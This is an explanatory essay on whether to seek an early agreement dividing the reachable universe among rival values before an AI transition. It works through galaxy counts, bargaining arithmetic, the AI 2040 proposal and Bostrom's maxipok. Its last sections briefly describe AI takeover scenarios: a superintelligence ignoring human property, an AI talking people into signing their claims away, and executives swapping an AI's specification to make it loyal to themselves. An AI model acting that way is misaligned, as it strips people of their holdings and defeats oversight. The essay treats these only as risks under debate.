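# Whether to press now for a division of the cosmic future among rival values

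## What would be divided, and what pressing for it now means

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. States have signed treaties about space but have never settled who would get a galaxy, and hardly anyone had a reason to ask until the recent rise of artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect a transition, a period in which AI comes to do most intellectual and physical work and power may shift abruptly. They worry that whoever emerges with the most power could go on to take nearly everything beyond Earth. One possible remedy is a division, an agreement that gives different people, states or value systems their own shares of the cosmic endowment. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about whether to press for a division now, before the transition.

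### How much there is

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies lie within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. That makes about 10²¹ stars in total, and more than one galaxy for every person now alive. MacAskill and Moorhouse write for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

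The endowment starts much closer to Earth than that. Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and nearly all the rest escapes into space. Earth's share is the area of its disc, πR², divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit, 4πd². With R at about 6,400 kilometres and d at about 150 million kilometres, the share is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. (MacAskill and Moorhouse mistakenly print "two-billionths", which is about four times too large.) An industry that collected even a thousandth of the Sun's light would have about two million times the energy that falls on Earth.

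Most of the visible universe is already out of reach because the expansion of space is accelerating. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal leaving Earth today could only ever reach galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those astronomers can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure by the Hubble Space Telescope, are already beyond that distance, though telescopes still detect the light they emitted long ago.

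Ord's 20 billion is a ceiling, since nothing with mass travels at the speed of light. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) counted only bright galaxies and assumed that probes coast, losing speed as space expands. It estimated that probes could reach 4.1 billion galaxies if launched at 99% of light speed and 116 million, about one thirty-sixth as many, if launched at half light speed. The number falls less steeply with speed under Ord's rule. A ship that keeps re-accelerating to a fraction f of light speed gets f times as far as light does and so covers f³ of the volume, or an eighth at half speed. The figure of 10 billion is therefore accurate to within a factor of a few for very fast ships and far too high for slow ones. Even the lowest of these numbers is enormous, though, so the case for or against a division hardly depends on which is right.

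There is no cosmological deadline either. The reachable region loses about three galaxies a year, but its volume shrinks by only about one part in 5 billion annually. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total, so a delay would be worthwhile if it improved the odds of success even slightly. These estimates assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model, and without that acceleration the estimates would need revising.

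### Why AI brings the question forward

If settling the stars can wait, the reason to press for a division now must lie elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Space would become worth competing for within this century only if industry could also run and expand itself, small probes could copy themselves at their destination, and early claims would last.

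Armstrong and Sandberg modelled self-expanding industry using the example of dismantling Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They use a tenth of the power to launch material into orbit, where other machines turn it into more collectors and beam the energy back. The model allows five years for each batch. Because the new collectors supply power to launch more material, the work speeds up. The planet is gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four, leaving a swarm of collectors around the Sun.

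Whoever starts such a process first may end up far ahead, depending on how fast capacity grows. A one-year lead leaves the leader about 15% ahead if capacity doubles every five years, but with about 4,000 times the follower's capacity if it doubles every month. In that case, little may be left for the follower to claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation with Russia, which grew fifty-fold in territory between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and drew on that land long after the advantage had passed. In space, a leader might not need weapons. It could outgrow everyone else without making them poorer, and once off Earth it would have a positional advantage over latecomers, who would still have to climb out of Earth's gravity.

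Nobody has built anything like this. Armstrong and Sandberg asked only whether known physics permits it, and said that working out whether, when and how people could build such machines is a far subtler task. They expected AI and self-copying machines to become available within "the next few millennia". That now looks much too slow for AI, but the factories may take longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect less of an explosion in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, and mining an airless planet seems to be one of those fields. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, published in 2022, called truly self-sustaining settlements "a long way off".

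The probes look cheap at first sight. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a 30-gram payload that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself from the rock, and they found that six hours of the Sun's output would launch enough of them for every galaxy in range. But the 30 grams are a guess, somewhere between a bacterium and a 500-tonne design from 1980. With the 500-tonne version the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of sunlight. Braking is harder still. A probe must carry the fuel to stop, and the fuel adds to the mass that the launcher has to accelerate. These are Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for the 30-gram payload:

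| Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch mass, antimatter rocket | Launch mass, fusion rocket | Launch mass, fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 79 grams | 20 kilograms | 31 tonnes |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | 3.2 kilograms | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tonnes |

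The last entry is nearly 500 times the mass of the Earth. The large estimates of what is reachable therefore depend on antimatter rockets, the most speculative option, or on a better way to brake, such as a magnetic sail or the drag of cosmic expansion. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with about the energy of a grenade, which is why Armstrong and Sandberg allow for forty probes per galaxy. Ord points out that a craft would also have to survive millions of years between galaxies and still work on arrival. These difficulties would reduce how much could be reached and delay reaching it, but they would not obviously make it matter less who sets out first.

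The case for pressing now depends on whether early claims last. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems are probably defence-dominant, meaning that they are much easier to hold than to take. Because of the distances involved, an attacker would use a great deal of resources for little gain, and a defender could surround its system with dust that would destroy anything arriving at near light speed. In a footnote they add that they know of no canonical treatment of the subject and that popular fiction depicts the opposite.

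Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has since presented a fuller analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which considers a war between two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. A laser gives no warning, but the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that moves about at random is safe. A projectile at 90% of light speed can steer, but it gives the defender up to 250,000 years of notice, and a slight push makes it miss. Invasion ships fare worst because they need fuel to brake and more fuel to accelerate that fuel, according to the passage from Millidge in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). The same problem makes the table above so steep. Wiblin concludes that "whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it".

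The defender in this analysis is an old and rather paranoid civilisation with billions of mobile habitats. Wiblin is clear that humanity, on one planet with a predictable orbit, is not like this. A probe that landed last year with a rival's probe close behind is not like this either. The analysis makes it plausible that a long-established claim could be defended, but it is much less informative about the first decades after landing, which matter most for a scramble. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal to send an enforcing AI with every ship, still treats defence dominance as uncertain. It adds that settlers in a free-for-all might burn up a good part of the resources just to get there faster, though it acknowledges that nobody knows how large the waste would be.

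### Values, trades and lock-in

The parties to a division could be value systems rather than countries. A value system is a view of what is worth bringing about, such as a religion, a moral theory or a national ideal. Two sisters act on different value systems when one leaves her savings to the church and the other leaves hers to an animal shelter. A division would let people pursue their own values without first deciding who is right, which is part of its appeal to those who distrust grand plans. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, holds that "committing today to some particular vision would be a great mistake", and would rather aim for a world in which many moral outlooks can flourish and many futures remain open. People disagree about whether a division would keep futures open or close them.

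How much a party wants matters as well. If its values are linear, twice the resources are always twice as good. A donor who buys mosquito nets thinks roughly like this, since the ten-thousandth net protects a child as well as the first. Modest resources can almost fully satisfy satiable values. Someone who wants a warm house and time with friends, for example, gets little from a second house. Satisfying such values would take only a small share of 10 billion galaxies, so the hard bargaining would be between parties whose values are linear and opposed.

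Some of that bargaining could be moral trade, an exchange that leaves each party with an outcome better by its own moral view. Suppose a woman cares most about animals and her flatmate cares most about famine. He gives up meat, she gives fifty pounds a month to famine relief, and each thinks the world is better for it. Such trades are harder across space. In an example from Forethought, Earl, on Earth, agrees to devote resources to pure pleasure if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs digital copies of Earl. Earl can hardly tell from that distance what Andy's computers are doing, and news that Andy cheated would take about two million years to arrive.

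Much of the urgency comes from the possibility of lock-in, a state of affairs that, once reached, can hardly be changed for a very long time. The street layout of many old towns is a mild example, since the houses have been replaced but the streets still follow the routes carts took centuries ago. First claims on star systems could be a far more serious lock-in. If the claimants had cruel or empty values, the result might count as an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have held. But a division could be a lock-in too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make treaties so enforceable that they persist even if every party comes to regret them.

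A milder option is a moratorium, an agreed delay in claiming or using space resources that leaves open who gets them. Forethought's proposal might involve one, since probes would have to wait while people worked out the rules for the AI on board. Supporters of an early division reply that there is a window in which rivals would still accept a division because none is sure of winning everything.

### Four things that "pressing" can mean

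Pressing for a division can mean researching how one might work (what a share would consist of, who would count as a party, how anyone would check compliance), talking privately to experts and officials, campaigning in public, or urging governments and companies to sign a binding agreement. People who argue about timing often don't distinguish between these activities, even though a bad paper wastes a few months of its author's time and a bad treaty enforced by AI might be permanent.

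Forethought's nightwatchman proposal is research. It leaves open how people would choose the rules, and recommends that they fix any final version only after careful reflection. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is closer to public campaigning. It is a long scenario, published as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It too leaves some of the drafting for later. Its supplement on space governance would ban torture and slavery in space, but acknowledges that fixing the exact bounds might take reflection by advanced AI.

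An essay of July 2026, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, shows why the distinction between accepting a particular split and studying possible splits matters. It objects that in the scenario's epilogue, the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI ends up in permanent property rights over cosmic resources. If the objection is entirely right, nobody should sign that split, but that is no reason to stop studying splits. The critic arguably needs the research more than anyone, to find out whether equal shares per person or some other division would do better. Other objections do apply to the research itself. *On owning galaxies* attributes the idea that property rights will survive superintelligence to a "huge lack of imagination", and if that is right, a careful study of who should own which galaxy is mostly wasted effort.

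Some critics say an early push is premature because nobody yet knows enough about values, physics or future AI to draw up shares that should bind anyone. Others argue that it is premature because there is more urgent work to do, above all preventing existential catastrophe, and time spent on dividing galaxies would be taken from that work.

Critics who call pressing now counterproductive say that advocates who talk about dividing galaxies will lose the credibility they need for more immediate problems. They also say that talk of shares could start a race to secure them, which is the outcome a division should prevent.

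## The case for agreeing on a division before the transition

Supporters of an early division hold that rivals should agree on shares while none of them knows who would otherwise take everything. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give an early version of this argument, using the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know what place in society they would have. His question was a thought experiment, but with advanced AI some of the ignorance is real, because nobody is sure when or where it will arrive or who will build it. Bostrom and colleagues infer that most parties would benefit from something like insurance, in which those who gain from the technology share part of the gains with everyone else.

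### Why rivals might agree now and refuse later

If a leader has an 80% chance of ending up with the whole cosmic endowment and a rival has the other 20%, then without an agreement one of them gets everything and the other gets nothing. An agreement to split it 80/20 would guarantee each side its share, assuming for now that it would still bind whoever came out ahead. Neither side can expect more galaxies on average by signing. The agreement only removes the risk, and how much that is worth depends on how value grows with resources.

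Suppose value grows with the square root of resources, so that four times as many galaxies are only twice as good, and the whole endowment has a value of 1. An 80% chance of winning everything is then worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 to the leader, while a guaranteed 80% share is worth √0.8, or about 0.89. For the rival, a 20% chance of winning everything is worth 0.20, and a guaranteed 20% share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45. Both gain by signing, the rival far more than the leader. But if the leader wins before they sign, giving away a fifth of the endowment would cut the value it gets from 1 to 0.89, so it has no reason to share unless it cares about the rival or the rival's values.

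Both sides would in fact accept less than their odds. The leader does better by signing as long as the square root of its share exceeds 0.8, which means a share above 64%. The rival needs only 4%. That leaves 32% of the endowment for them to haggle over. In general, a leader with probability p of winning needs p² and its rival needs (1 − p)², which leaves 2p(1 − p):

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
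|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1.98% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On these assumptions, the opportunity to agree on a division shrinks gradually. A rival with a 1% chance could still hope for almost 2% of the endowment, or nearly 200 million of the 10 billion galaxies. Nobody knows how quickly the odds will change or what event would settle them. It might be the first superintelligent AI or, if that doesn't settle them, the first Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun like the one Armstrong and Sandberg modelled. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives whoever starts such a swarm a high chance of lasting dominance.

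The table also assumes that the two sides agree about the odds, and rivals often don't. With diminishing returns, a deal is still possible if the sides are somewhat overconfident, but not if they are much more so. If the leader puts its own chance at 80% and the rival puts its own at 40%, they need shares of 64% and 16%, which leaves 20% to bargain over. If they put their chances at 90% and 50%, they need 81% and 25%, which adds up to 106%, so no division would satisfy both.

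Parties with linear values gain nothing from replacing a gamble with a sure share equal to their odds of winning. A leader with an 80% chance of taking everything values a sure 80% exactly as much as the gamble, and would refuse 79%. The rival is likewise indifferent between a sure 20% and a 20% chance of everything. Such parties could still have a reason to agree if it avoided the waste of a contest. If a scramble for galaxies used up a tenth of the endowment, the gambles would be worth only 72% and 18% of it, and an agreement would save the other 10% for the two sides to share.

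The most likely signatories are people with satiable values, the weaker side, and anyone who expects a contest to be ruinous. The least likely is a confident leader with linear values, who is also the party a division most needs to restrain. This seems the biggest weakness of the window argument. Bostrom and colleagues think typical people have diminishing returns in power as well as wealth, so most would rather be sure of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none. That is plausible, but the heads of great powers and AI companies may not be typical.

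People can also value resources linearly for non-moral reasons. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how people with different values might reach a very good future, points out that someone could think twice as many blissful copies of himself would be twice as good, or could want to collect galaxies. Others might want positional goods, such as more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has, and no division can satisfy two people who each want more than the other.

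### Would a winner share anyway?

If the winner's values are satiable, an agreement beforehand might be unnecessary, because the winner could keep one galaxy, give away the rest and lose almost nothing it values. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that paying everyone alive $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times the size of the 2017 economy, or about six doublings. An extremely rich state might be able to give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% would then matter very little compared with whether it gave anything at all.

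Giving by today's rich offers some evidence of how likely a winner would be to give nothing. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would bring in $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Forethought takes this as a weak sign that greater wealth would not make people spend a much larger fraction on altruism. The figure is still reassuring for satiable values, since 6% of the endowment is 600 million galaxies. But it is an average over thousands of people living under laws, taxes and public scrutiny, so it is little evidence of what a single unchecked winner would do.

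For satiable values, then, an early agreement mostly protects against a winner who gives them nothing. A guaranteed minimum would provide that protection without anyone having to settle who gets the other 99%. Bostrom and colleagues call the aim "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They argue that even a selfishly inclined winner might accept it, because someone who is unsure which moral claims are true can honour many of the less demanding ones while giving up very little.

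Most of humanity has no realistic chance of winning, so under the formula above the least they would accept is zero. A bargain that follows the odds would therefore serve the United States, China and a few companies, and could leave out nearly everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues argue for including everyone on grounds of fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk that it destroys humanity, so she should also share in the benefits if it goes well. This moral argument, however, gives the powerful no selfish reason to sign.

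### How one split could serve many values

A division can do more than insure people when they want galaxies for different purposes, a possibility the window argument leaves out. Forethought imagines a society in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, who think the best world is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. The majority could make the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia while the minority took all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get a future close to the best it can imagine, although the majority would get only about one ten-billionth of the galaxies.

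The trade works because the two groups value different parts of the endowment. Suppose the majority values the region near Earth at 9 points and everything farther away at 1, and the minority values them the other way around. If each group takes half of each region, each gets 5 points. If the majority instead takes the whole near region and the minority the whole far one, each gets 9.

Location is only one such difference. Some groups might want habitable rocky planets, while others might want especially beautiful regions left alone. People alive today may want goods soon, and more patient groups could wait in return for more. Groups could also differ in their attitudes to risk, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Forethought compares a party with unusual wants to a millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy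 most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth because other collectors would rather have his money.

Sometimes two groups can use the same resources. Suppose one cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Splitting a galaxy evenly would give each group half of what the whole galaxy could produce for it. They could instead fill the galaxy with people who are both very happy and very wise. If that produced 90% of the possible bliss and wisdom, each group would get 90% instead of half. Whether such a compromise is possible depends on exactly what the groups want, and nobody has shown that one mind could be both extremely happy and extremely wise.

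Forethought also gives a reason why the date of the bargain matters even if the balance of power stays the same. Many people want comfort and security, which have steeply diminishing returns, and also faintly want more of something without limit. Today they would be satisfied with a deal that made them safe and comfortable. Once they are very rich, they will already have all the comfort they can use, so only the limitless wish will be left to bargain over, and satisfying it takes galaxies. An early deal would therefore be easier to reach. It would also be slightly uncomfortable, because it depends on people giving up things they would later want, and a well-advised person would foresee this and hold out for more.

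### Linear rivals and threats

In the same essay, Forethought is much less hopeful about parties whose values are linear and opposed. It gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Despite their shared interest in worship, Annie and Bob could each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because a temple used only to worship Annie's god cannot also be used to worship Bob's. When each side's ideal use of a galaxy is that specific, a compromise achieves little more than letting each keep what it has, so the outcome for each party depends almost entirely on the size of its original share.

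People with linear wants may also become more common. Wealth could shift people's attention to wants that never run out, and long reflection with AI advisers might lead more people to linear moral views. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were altruistic in the relevant way, so would be one in a hundred of those competing for the distant galaxies. Trade would do little to raise the altruists' share, so anyone who hopes for a future that is great on a linear moral view has to care about how the initial shares are set.

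Threats could do more damage than failed trades. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never existed. Carrying out even a few such threats could be disastrous if suffering counts for more than happiness. If a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the harm from using 1% of the endowment to carry out threats would slightly outweigh all the good the other 99% could do.

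According to Forethought, most moral views it considers are sensitive to threats of this kind. If nobody carried them out, only linear views would still fall well short of what they could achieve. Forethought is unsure whether rivals could agree on a legal system that reliably stopped threats, and says it has not looked deeply into the subject. Others have also published little on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

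The risk of extortion complicates the case for a division. Giving shares to many independent groups would give each of them the means to threaten the others, while a single ruler would have no rivals to extort. But a single ruler might choose to do the terrible things that an extortionist would threaten, and concentrated power also makes it less likely that anyone with good values has a say. A division therefore seems to need a ban on extortion from the start. On views that give suffering great weight, a treaty that allocated galaxies but left the ban for later could be worse than no treaty.

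### What AI 2040 proposes

The most detailed public proposal is in the epilogue and the space governance supplement of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026. It combines a few universal rules with a market in which everyone receives a claim on space resources and can trade it for assets on Earth. A reader commenting on the announcement estimated each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or roughly one galaxy. The epilogue also describes a plan that sets aside 10% of resources, or about a billion galaxies, for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement suggests protecting everyone's claims with an enforcing AI on each probe, an idea that Forethought later developed into its nightwatchman proposal.

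In the scenario, the parties don't make this bargain before the transition. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the sequence in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of AI chips. They raise the permitted level of AI capability in step, pause for years at about the level of top human experts, and allow superintelligence only around 2040. Governments then work out what to do with the galaxies in consultation with the superintelligent AIs.

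The chance to agree lasts that long because neither country pulls ahead. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, an equal start would turn into a ninefold American lead within ten years. To prevent this, the two countries confine AI-driven growth to zones that both can monitor. China accepts the arrangement partly because it is behind and prefers an enforced tie to a likely defeat. That fits the 80/20 example, in which the weaker side gains more from signing. People who want a division can therefore seek an agreement on shares soon, or try to keep power balanced until people are better able to agree. If the balance holds, an early agreement is less urgent.

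Critics have concentrated on the market. Some fear that the rich would buy up everyone else's galaxies, while a reader in the same discussion predicted the opposite, that there isn't enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. The $16 trillion that billionaires own today comes to about $2,000 for each person's claim. AI Futures Project has world output growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, and if the largest fortunes grew at the same rate, they would come to about $400,000 per claim. But by 2035 everyone in the scenario also receives a dividend of $1.6 million a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Today's billionaires and their heirs could therefore buy every claim only if people would sell their claims for about three months of dividends.

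Many people might sell their galaxies. Someone with satiable values has no use for a galaxy, and selling it could be one of the gains from trade described above. In Russia's voucher privatisation of the 1990s, many citizens sold their shares in state companies cheaply, and control soon passed to a few owners. Unlike those citizens, the people in AI 2040 would not badly need cash. They could still misjudge what they were selling, which may be why the supplement considers a waiting period before anyone can sell.

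Reserving a tenth of the distant galaxies for altruists is attractive because it would increase their share many times over if they make up only a hundredth of those competing. But it would be hard to decide who qualifies, because any test that people know about in advance rewards those who are good at passing it, and with a billion galaxies at stake, people would have a strong incentive to learn how to pass.

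Readers also asked AI Futures Project whether a ban on slavery and torture would be enough. One worried that believers would use their galaxies to create beings who worship them, or to raise populations that could never question a doctrine. A defender of the proposal replied that religious wars were once common, that each side thought it terrible to let the other win, and that agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other deals. The comparison is only partly fair, because Europeans who tolerated their neighbours' religion could also expect the neighbours' children to hear other views, while a believer with a capable AI could tell it to keep him and his descendants faithful for ever. The defender expected few people to do this, and suggested that rules might give people a right to leave.

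### Dividing by distance, or only guaranteeing a minimum

Another way to divide the endowment is by distance from Earth. In a stratified utopia, ordinary values govern Earth and its surroundings, and increasingly exotic ones govern the shells further out. The innermost shell might be the present world without extreme poverty or factory farming. In the next shells, people live for centuries or run as software, and the regions beyond those are optimised for purposes hard to recognise as human. This is a more finely graded version of the Milky Way trade. AI 2040 starts with a claim for each person and lets trade determine the final division, and a stratified utopia is one division that such trade might produce.

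Such a division would require four things to go right. Resources would have to flow to whoever values them most, ordinary and exotic values would both need real influence at the time, ordinary values would have to stay focused on what is nearby, and the arrangement would have to last. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. Some conflicts are also over a single place. Any number of distant galaxies would fail to settle a dispute between people who want to rebuild the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem and people who would mourn the loss of the Al-Aqsa Mosque there. The design also has the awkward feature of hiding the outer shells from those who live in the inner ones, in order to keep life near Earth ordinary.

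Bostrom and colleagues ask for less than either plan, since they don't say who should get which region. They want everyone alive at the transition to receive some benefit, widely acceptable values that need few resources to get them, and enough continuity that wealth and power don't become needlessly concentrated or get reassigned at random. In principle, AI 2040's proposal meets these aims fairly well, because everyone gets a claim, the universal rules protect basic interests, and trade lets people carry some of their existing wealth into the new world. Critics of the epilogue dislike that last feature, so continuity conflicts with equality here. An agreement limited to the first two aims would avoid that dispute and would probably be easier to reach early, but it would leave most of the endowment unassigned.

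### Do early proposals set the defaults?

Supporters of early discussion add that a proposal can matter even if nobody signs it, because later negotiators will start from whatever plans exist. Alexander presents AI 2040 this way in Astral Codex Ten. He cites the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that people who have already prepared a workable plan then get their way.

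There are already signs of this among researchers. The AI 2040 supplement mentioned its enforcing AI only in passing, and within seven weeks Forethought had added rules on updates, taxes and contracts. The stratified utopia likewise expanded Forethought's one-paragraph example about the Milky Way. Critics of the epilogue have mostly suggested changes to its design, such as a ban on selling claims, instead of starting over. But the field is very small, and its members read one another's work within days, an influence that diplomats don't share.

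Proposals of this kind can reach people in power. In a video about *AI 2040*, Rodriguez and Cox say that US Vice President Vance read the same team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. But that scenario was a warning about the next few years, and reading it did not commit him to anything. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project moved the material on galaxies out of the main text of *AI 2040* because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange. Officials are therefore least likely to see the pages most relevant to a division.

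A text may also count for little once real bargaining begins. Forethought observes that the result of any bargain depends heavily on who has power and on what happens if the talks fail. A leader with a 99% chance of winning will not accept half just because of a recommendation in a well-known scenario. Conduct may also matter more than documents. 80,000 Hours warns that a contest to be first on Mars, or first with a permanent base on the Moon, could establish uncooperative habits that long outlast the contest.

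Still, the balance of power usually allows more than one division that both sides would accept. In the 80/20 example, both sides do better than the gamble if the leader gets any share between 64% and 96%. Game theorists often use John Nash's rule, which picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here it would give the leader about 82%. Real negotiators may prefer something simpler that they have heard before, such as equal shares per person or a fixed minimum for everyone. A familiar draft could also influence who counts as a party. If it gives claims to individuals, anyone who wants states, religions or future generations to hold shares has to argue for a change.

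Even this influence depends on who negotiates. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said that by the time of the epilogue, people should mostly hand such questions to AIs, if the AIs are good enough at philosophy. It said it had described a specific arrangement to show what a solution might look like. AIs able to compare millions of possible treaties would have little reason to favour one from 2026. An early draft would matter much more if people had to settle the question themselves, in a hurry and with few alternatives.

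## The case for preventing catastrophe first

An agreement to divide the galaxies matters only if people survive to claim their shares and can make powerful AI respect it. Many people who worry about advanced AI think neither is assured, so they believe that anyone with time to work on dividing the cosmic endowment should work on preventing catastrophe instead.

### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this view. In a 2003 paper, he argued that utilitarians who want the largest expected sum of wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes this line before arguing against it. Bostrom later proposed a rule he called maxipok, under which anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids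 existential catastrophe.

On this view, the expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of what follows, and delay reduces that value very little. If waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable universe, as Ord estimates, then raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.016% would make up for the whole delay. People who survive without agreeing on a division can also still try to negotiate one later, perhaps on worse terms, but extinction would rule that out.

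Survival is also easier to agree on. A reader replying to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the Forethought essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on anything that locks in particular values. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, is uncomfortable shaping the future beyond making sure there is one, because visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. A division is meant to spare people from choosing a single vision, but they would still have to agree on the shares, who counts as a party and any rules that bind everyone.

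People who work on these risks think they are large. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026), 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Most of them chose this work because they already thought the danger was serious, so a broader group of experts would probably give lower numbers. But even a 5% chance that every share turns out to be worthless would justify a great deal of work to remove it.

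The rule can allow work on a division. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent global tyranny and a future in which an AI takes everything but keeps a few humans alive. If the likely alternative to a division is a single ruler who would waste the whole endowment, working on a division is a way to prevent catastrophe. Some supporters also claim that sharing agreements would make a catastrophe less likely by giving rivals less to fight over. The rule counts most clearly against people who expect a decent future anyway and want a division to improve it.

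### Could a share outlast a superintelligence?

Simon Lermen's January 2026 essay *On owning galaxies* mainly argues against the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. Lermen argues that property always rests on somebody's power to defend it. The Aztecs had gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. Venezuela has the world's largest oil reserves by some estimates, but a weak army. A title to a galaxy would be an entry in a government database, and a superintelligence would be far more powerful than the government.

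Lermen also considers less hostile cases. Multiple AIs might respect one another's property because that takes fewer resources than war, but humans would not be parties to the arrangement. An AI that nominally respected human contracts could talk people into signing their property away. And an AI that really cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

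Scott Alexander, whom Lermen had listed as "perhaps" a believer in galaxy ownership, replied in the comments. He agreed that property rights might not survive and that nobody would get anything if AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. But he thought there was a strong possibility that AI would follow a company's written specification, much as a good remote worker follows an employer's policies. It would serve its users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, which the government would later join. Existing institutions would then carry over. Money could keep its value, partly because powerful people would want it to and nobody would have time to organise a revolution.

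Other readers doubted that the people in charge would leave the specification alone. Alexander answered that a chief executive who wanted an AI loyal only to himself would need a new, obedient and extremely competent alignment team. The team would have to spend months changing every important model without anyone telling the government. He compared this with a hospital boss trying to get the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes. One reader replied that it might be much easier for a whole company to turn its AI against the rest of the world. Another suggested that an executive with the right passwords could replace the document at the last moment.

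A more basic objection was that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots, so they deal mostly with which requests to refuse and hardly at all with what a superintelligence should do if it had the chance to take over. A model might also learn to follow the specification in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones. Alexander conceded that no existing alignment method fully generalises. But he argued that if people survive, somebody will have found one that does, and it could well be developed from the present approach.

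*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had already prompted the same dispute. They argued that once AI and robots can replace all human labour, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and inequality will grow without limit unless governments tax wealth heavily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, compared their faith in property law to writing a claim of ownership on an index card in crayon and showing it to the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that property had not withstood past changes of this size. The technology analyst Ben Thompson found it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey humans and the property law of 2025.

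Critics of the essay also saw problems whether or not AIs could own property. If they could, the ones that invested best would eventually own nearly everything, even if nobody stole from humans. If they couldn't, it would be hard to run an economy in which they did all the work. Rulers have also often seized the wealth of groups that were rich but powerless, and humans would by then be such a group.

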